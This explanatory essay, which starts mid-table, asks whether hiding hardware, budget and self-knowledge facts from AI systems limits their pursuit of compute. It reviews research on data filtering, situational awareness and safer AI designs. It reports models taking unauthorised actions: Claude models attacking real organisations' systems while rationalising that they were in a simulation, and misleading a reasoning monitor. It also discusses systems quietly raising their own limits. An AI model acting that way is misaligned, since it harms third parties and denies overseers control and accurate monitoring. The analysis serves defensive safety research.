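| Weights and circuits | Changing chosen weights or circuits | Opening the weights file, if it has access | Help with finding faults inside the network |
| Size and architecture | Calculating how many processors a copy needs; redesigning the network | Published descriptions, the size of the weights file, a trial run | Help with planning memory and costs |
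| Hardware and precision | Writing faster code for the chip; choosing a cheaper number format | Settings files, timing tests, error messages | Warnings about a faulty chip or the wrong format |
| Which account or machine runs it, and who sets its budget | Raising only its own limit; moving its own work elsewhere | Logs, lists of running jobs, changing something and watching the effect | Requests that reach the right person |
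| Returns to compute | Choosing sensibly between four hours and eight | Its own past scores, published results for similar systems | Requests that match the value of the work |
| That it is a running system at all | Deliberately getting more compute for itself | Instructions, conversations, the effects of its own outputs | Most of what makes an assistant useful |

If the van company hides everything in the first three rows from its routing program, the program can still compare its routes after one minute with its routes after five. If the routes are getting shorter, it can request ten more minutes from the operator.

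To block that request by withholding information, the company would have to hide the fact that more time helps. This fact appears in exam advice, chess commentary and almost any account of difficult work. Even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an AI without built-in situational awareness, notes that "better solutions can be obtained with more resources". A filter that removed every such statement would remove a large part of ordinary writing, and the program could relearn the fact from a single run.

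Hiding the exact returns to compute is more feasible but may backfire. In the four-hour example, a system that knows only that more time helps has no reason to stop at four hours, so it might ask for eight. That costs the operator $20 if each doubling of time actually adds 8 points, and $115 if it adds 2.

Withholding technical details makes it harder for a system to gain compute indirectly, by doing more work on the same hardware. For example, the memory calculation for the 70-billion-weight model showed that a coarser number format could free a processor. Without technical facts, a system would have to find such savings by trial and error, and they may be its only option if it can't extend its run.

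The fourth row is more relevant to unapproved requests for time. A copy of the routing program that can edit the list of limits but lacks its job number has to guess which limit is its own or raise all forty. Hiding where the limits are, which account pays and who can approve a change would therefore probably do more to prevent such edits than hiding circuits.

### Can better reasoning fill the gaps?

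According to *The Reasoning Trap*, hiding facts can't work for long, because better reasoning itself leads to situational awareness. The argument goes like this:

1. Rules of inference apply to every subject. A rule that is valid for metals is also valid for AI systems.
2. Training that improves reasoning in general therefore improves a model's reasoning about itself.
3. Leading models already have some facts about themselves to reason from, such as who developed them and when their training data ends.
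4. A better reasoner can draw more conclusions from these facts, so its situational awareness is at least as high as before.

For example, a model might observe that it writes one token at a time and remembers nothing between conversations. It could conclude that it is a transformer, the usual design for a language model, trained on a fixed body of text. According to the paper, filtering the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the model can also learn about itself from the conversation and from any text about AI systems in general.

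The paper's second step needs experiments, but the paper has none. A model may apply the rules of logic better in some subjects than in others, even though the rules are the same. The contract experiment suggested that models can be much better at mathematics than at predicting their own success.

One of the paper's examples contains a logical error. Its premises are that systems trained on human ratings give answers people like and that "I" give such answers, and its conclusion is that "I" was probably trained on human ratings. The paper calls this modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". But the example infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q", which isn't valid. The conclusion may still be a good guess, but only if other kinds of training would be less likely to produce the same answers.

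The fourth step also assumes that a better reasoner never loses a conclusion it could reach before, but better reasoning should lead a system to drop some of its wrong conclusions about itself. The paper also suggests a formula in which improvements in deduction, induction and finding explanations multiply each other's effects. Improving each by 0.3 raises awareness by 1.197, while improving only one by 0.9 raises it by 0.9. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is at best an illustration.

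Even if the argument is right, reasoning can't replace missing evidence. No system can deduce that it has 70 billion weights or runs on machine 9 from the fact that it writes one token at a time. But a system can hardly avoid evidence that more time helps, so better reasoning is most likely to recover the facts it needs to make a simple request for more time.

The paper accepts that partial measures can help, such as limiting a model's access to facts about itself. It compares them to a lock that is harder, but not impossible, to pick.

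### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter can delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can put such evidence together. They trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, further on the distances between known cities and an unknown place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but none of the training documents said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply name one listed as nearby.

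The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. The model did consistently better than the baseline, although the questions contained no distances. In other tasks, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the function connecting them.

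The models had probably worked out the answers during training. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers gave it up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead, though they didn't let it reason step by step.

These inferences were unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hints are enough. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task tried with both, which suggests that today's much stronger models would recover more.

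A model could learn the returns to compute from data that doesn't state them directly. Suppose a company trains a model on its old job records after deleting every comment about the benefits of longer runs. The records still list each run's length and score, so the model could learn how the two are related. It couldn't learn the job number of its next run, because the old records contain no evidence about it.

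### What stayed hidden after filtering

Filtering can be effective when a fact is precise and appears in few documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The milder one used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

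The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, while the safeguards added after training quickly failed.

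O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, since someone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands more. They think suitable text may be harder to get. The dataset used in these attacks and related material cost more than $200,000 to make, according to the dataset's creators.

Restoring the knowledge through the prompt was much easier. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, made them worse at using the summaries. But none of the safeguards withstood a combination of further training and text in the prompt.

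Like a model with the summary in its prompt, a system that can search the web or open technical files can use details it didn't learn in training. Filtering its training data might leave it unable to recall how a chip's memory works, but it could still read the manual. Facts about its own machine may never have been in the training data, so hiding them depends on which files and commands the system can use.

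Filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues also speculate that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while general tendencies don't depend on any particular facts. The layout of a new chip is precise knowledge. A filter can't fully remove the fact that more time helps, because too many documents support it.

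### Filtering text about AI

A developer could also remove text about AI in general, so that a model has less to apply to itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tried this with models of the same size. The filter looked for general discussion of AI and for negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the data in the main stage of training, and the researchers replaced these documents with others that had passed. The models kept some basic knowledge of AI.

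The researchers were more interested in behaviour than knowledge. They wrote 4,174 questions with the help of another AI model. Each question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The bad action would serve many goals, such as by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

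Adding text worked better than removing it. Another model trained on the unfiltered data plus artificial documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of its training data. It chose the bad action 9% of the time on the main questions and 6% on the second set. Combining the filter with the added documents worked about as well as the documents alone.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. The added documents often describe a system that considers the bad action, rejects it and explains why. A model that has never read about AI systems taking extra compute may likewise have no reason to think that doing so is wrong.

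The models in the experiment were small, and they picked one of two actions instead of carrying out a plan. The researchers also didn't measure whether the filtered model knew less about itself. Still, the results suggest that knowing less about AI can make bad choices somewhat less common, but good examples help much more.

Adding documents was also more practical than filtering, because the documents had most of their effect even when the researchers included them only near the end of training, while the filter applied to the data from the start. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model detect when someone is watching it. Details of how an operator detects unusual processor use might also be worth filtering.

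### Why withhold anything?

Withholding a fact may delay a system even if the system can recover it. To find out which machine it is running on, the system has to read a log, run a test or ask someone, and an operator can watch for these steps. If the fact is in its instructions, the system can start planning immediately, and the operator sees nothing unusual until it acts.

Withholding also makes complicated plans less likely to work. Suppose a system tries to start another copy of itself and has to guess the number format, the processor's memory and the location of the weights file. If it has an even chance of getting each one right and needs all three, the plan succeeds one time in eight. The failed attempts may also leave error messages that reveal what it was trying to do.

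Withholding facts also improves security, even if the system itself would never misuse them. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing its instructions can learn whatever they contain, including any names of machines and accounts. A routing program doesn't need these names to plan routes, so including them adds risk with little benefit.

### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a more ambitious design for a system that, like Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, is meant to be useful without making plans of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe it as having "no built-in situational awareness" and no lasting goals. It consists of a world model that proposes explanations for what people have observed and an inference machine that uses those explanations to estimate the probability of an answer. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

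According to the Scientist AI proposal, a system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence (including knowledge), goals, and affordances (the actions it can take in the world). Removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. The Scientist AI has no goals and very limited affordances, so its safety doesn't depend mainly on ignorance. It can know a great deal about AI systems, including agents that deceive people, and still only report probabilities.

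This also answers part of the old argument about oracles. More computing power should make the Scientist AI's predictions more accurate, but if the design works, it has no goal that would lead it to get more. It could correctly answer that another hour of computing would improve its predictions without trying to get that hour.

Other software could undo the effect of withholding technical details. A user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers automatically, and report the results back. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this could turn the system into an agent and give it situational awareness. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block questions or answers that are too likely to cause harm, along with laws and security measures.

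A later version of the proposal depends even less on keeping the system unaware of itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that can forecast the effects of its own answers, such as how drivers react to its traffic forecast. It is "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

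The training data also records most text as something a person wrote, not as a fact. If someone writes "I need more processors", the predictor learns that a person made this claim in a certain context. This is meant to help the predictor explain why people want things without learning to want them itself.

The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm because of hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate the harm of its answers in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that very few possible predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training favours those few.

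The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the predictor, and the paper lists requirements for labelling the training data but gives no complete method. A predictor that can forecast the effects of its own answers must represent something about its place in the world. The researchers now think this can be safe if the predictor has no stake in the outcome, a change since 2025 that is relevant to withholding technical details.

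### What do people lose?

A system that lacks information about its own condition can't report when something is wrong with it. A language model running on a faulty processor or in too coarse a number format can still write fluent text, so users may not notice the errors. *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, the study that gave two models a sensor for precision, suggests that a model that can detect such a problem could warn its user, lower its confidence or ask for a rerun on another machine. Developers lose these warnings if they hide the precision from the model and remove any means of measuring it.

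Telling the model its settings may not be enough because, as Dai and Fan point out, a label records what someone configured, which may differ from what the machine computed. If the software reports 16 bits but runs in 4, the label will mislead the model.

Hiding functional facts can do more harm in everyday use. In the four-hour example, the system needed a roughly correct estimate of its own score to see that it should hand the batch to a human expert. A developer who hides a model's past results from it removes one of the best ways to correct its overconfidence.

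Removing text about AI from the training data could also make a model less useful to people who build and run AI systems. Tice and colleagues found only a small drop in average score, from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.48 for the filtered one. But their seven tests covered general knowledge, simple reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and none tested whether the model could help an engineer choose a number format or repair training code.

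A developer can avoid some of these losses by supplying a hidden fact only when someone needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it works with trusted users. The van company could similarly let its program read the hardware logs while an engineer investigates a fault.

### When the instructions are false

A developer might go further than withholding details and give a system false information, for example that nobody can change its time limit. The system may then act confidently on that belief, when it might have checked or asked if the detail had only been withheld.

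Implanting a false belief through training is also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite thousands of biology documents to contain errors, then added them to the training data. They found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and further training on these documents often increased what the filtered models appeared to know. The researchers suspect that the separate errors never added up to a consistent false picture. The documents may also have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better on the tests.

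False statements in a system's instructions can cause trouble even when nobody intends to deceive it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and published a detailed assessment in September.

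Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation as too simple and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

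The three models studied in detail behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

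An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it continued in most reruns.

The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised its target was a real company but assumed the test allowed it to attack. The original instructions hadn't specified which systems were part of the test. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For this model, missing information about permission mattered more than missing details about its hardware or its own workings.

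The false belief could also mislead the people in charge. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to rule out real harm.

False instructions can't be the whole cause of such behaviour, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

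An operator who tells a system that its budget is imaginary takes a similar risk. Suppose the van company tests its program with a "practice" account that, by mistake, can rent real machines. The company has told the program that the money isn't real, so the program has little reason to limit its spending. If it receives a real invoice, it may treat the invoice as part of the exercise.

### Limiting knowledge or limiting permissions

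Limits on permissions and budgets don't depend on what a system knows. If the van program can't edit its time limit and its account can't rent machines, it still has to ask for ten more minutes even if it knows every detail of its chips. Hiding those details while leaving the limit in a file it can edit gives much weaker protection. But permissions can fail, as they did in the Anthropic incidents, where the models had unintended internet access. Anthropic thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test systems had been isolated as planned, but it also wants its models to behave well when such protections fail. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats a trustworthy predictor such as the Scientist AI and independent controls on the wider system as complementary. Withholding details is most useful alongside enforced limits, because a system that gets past one of those limits by accident will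 have less information about what else it could reach.
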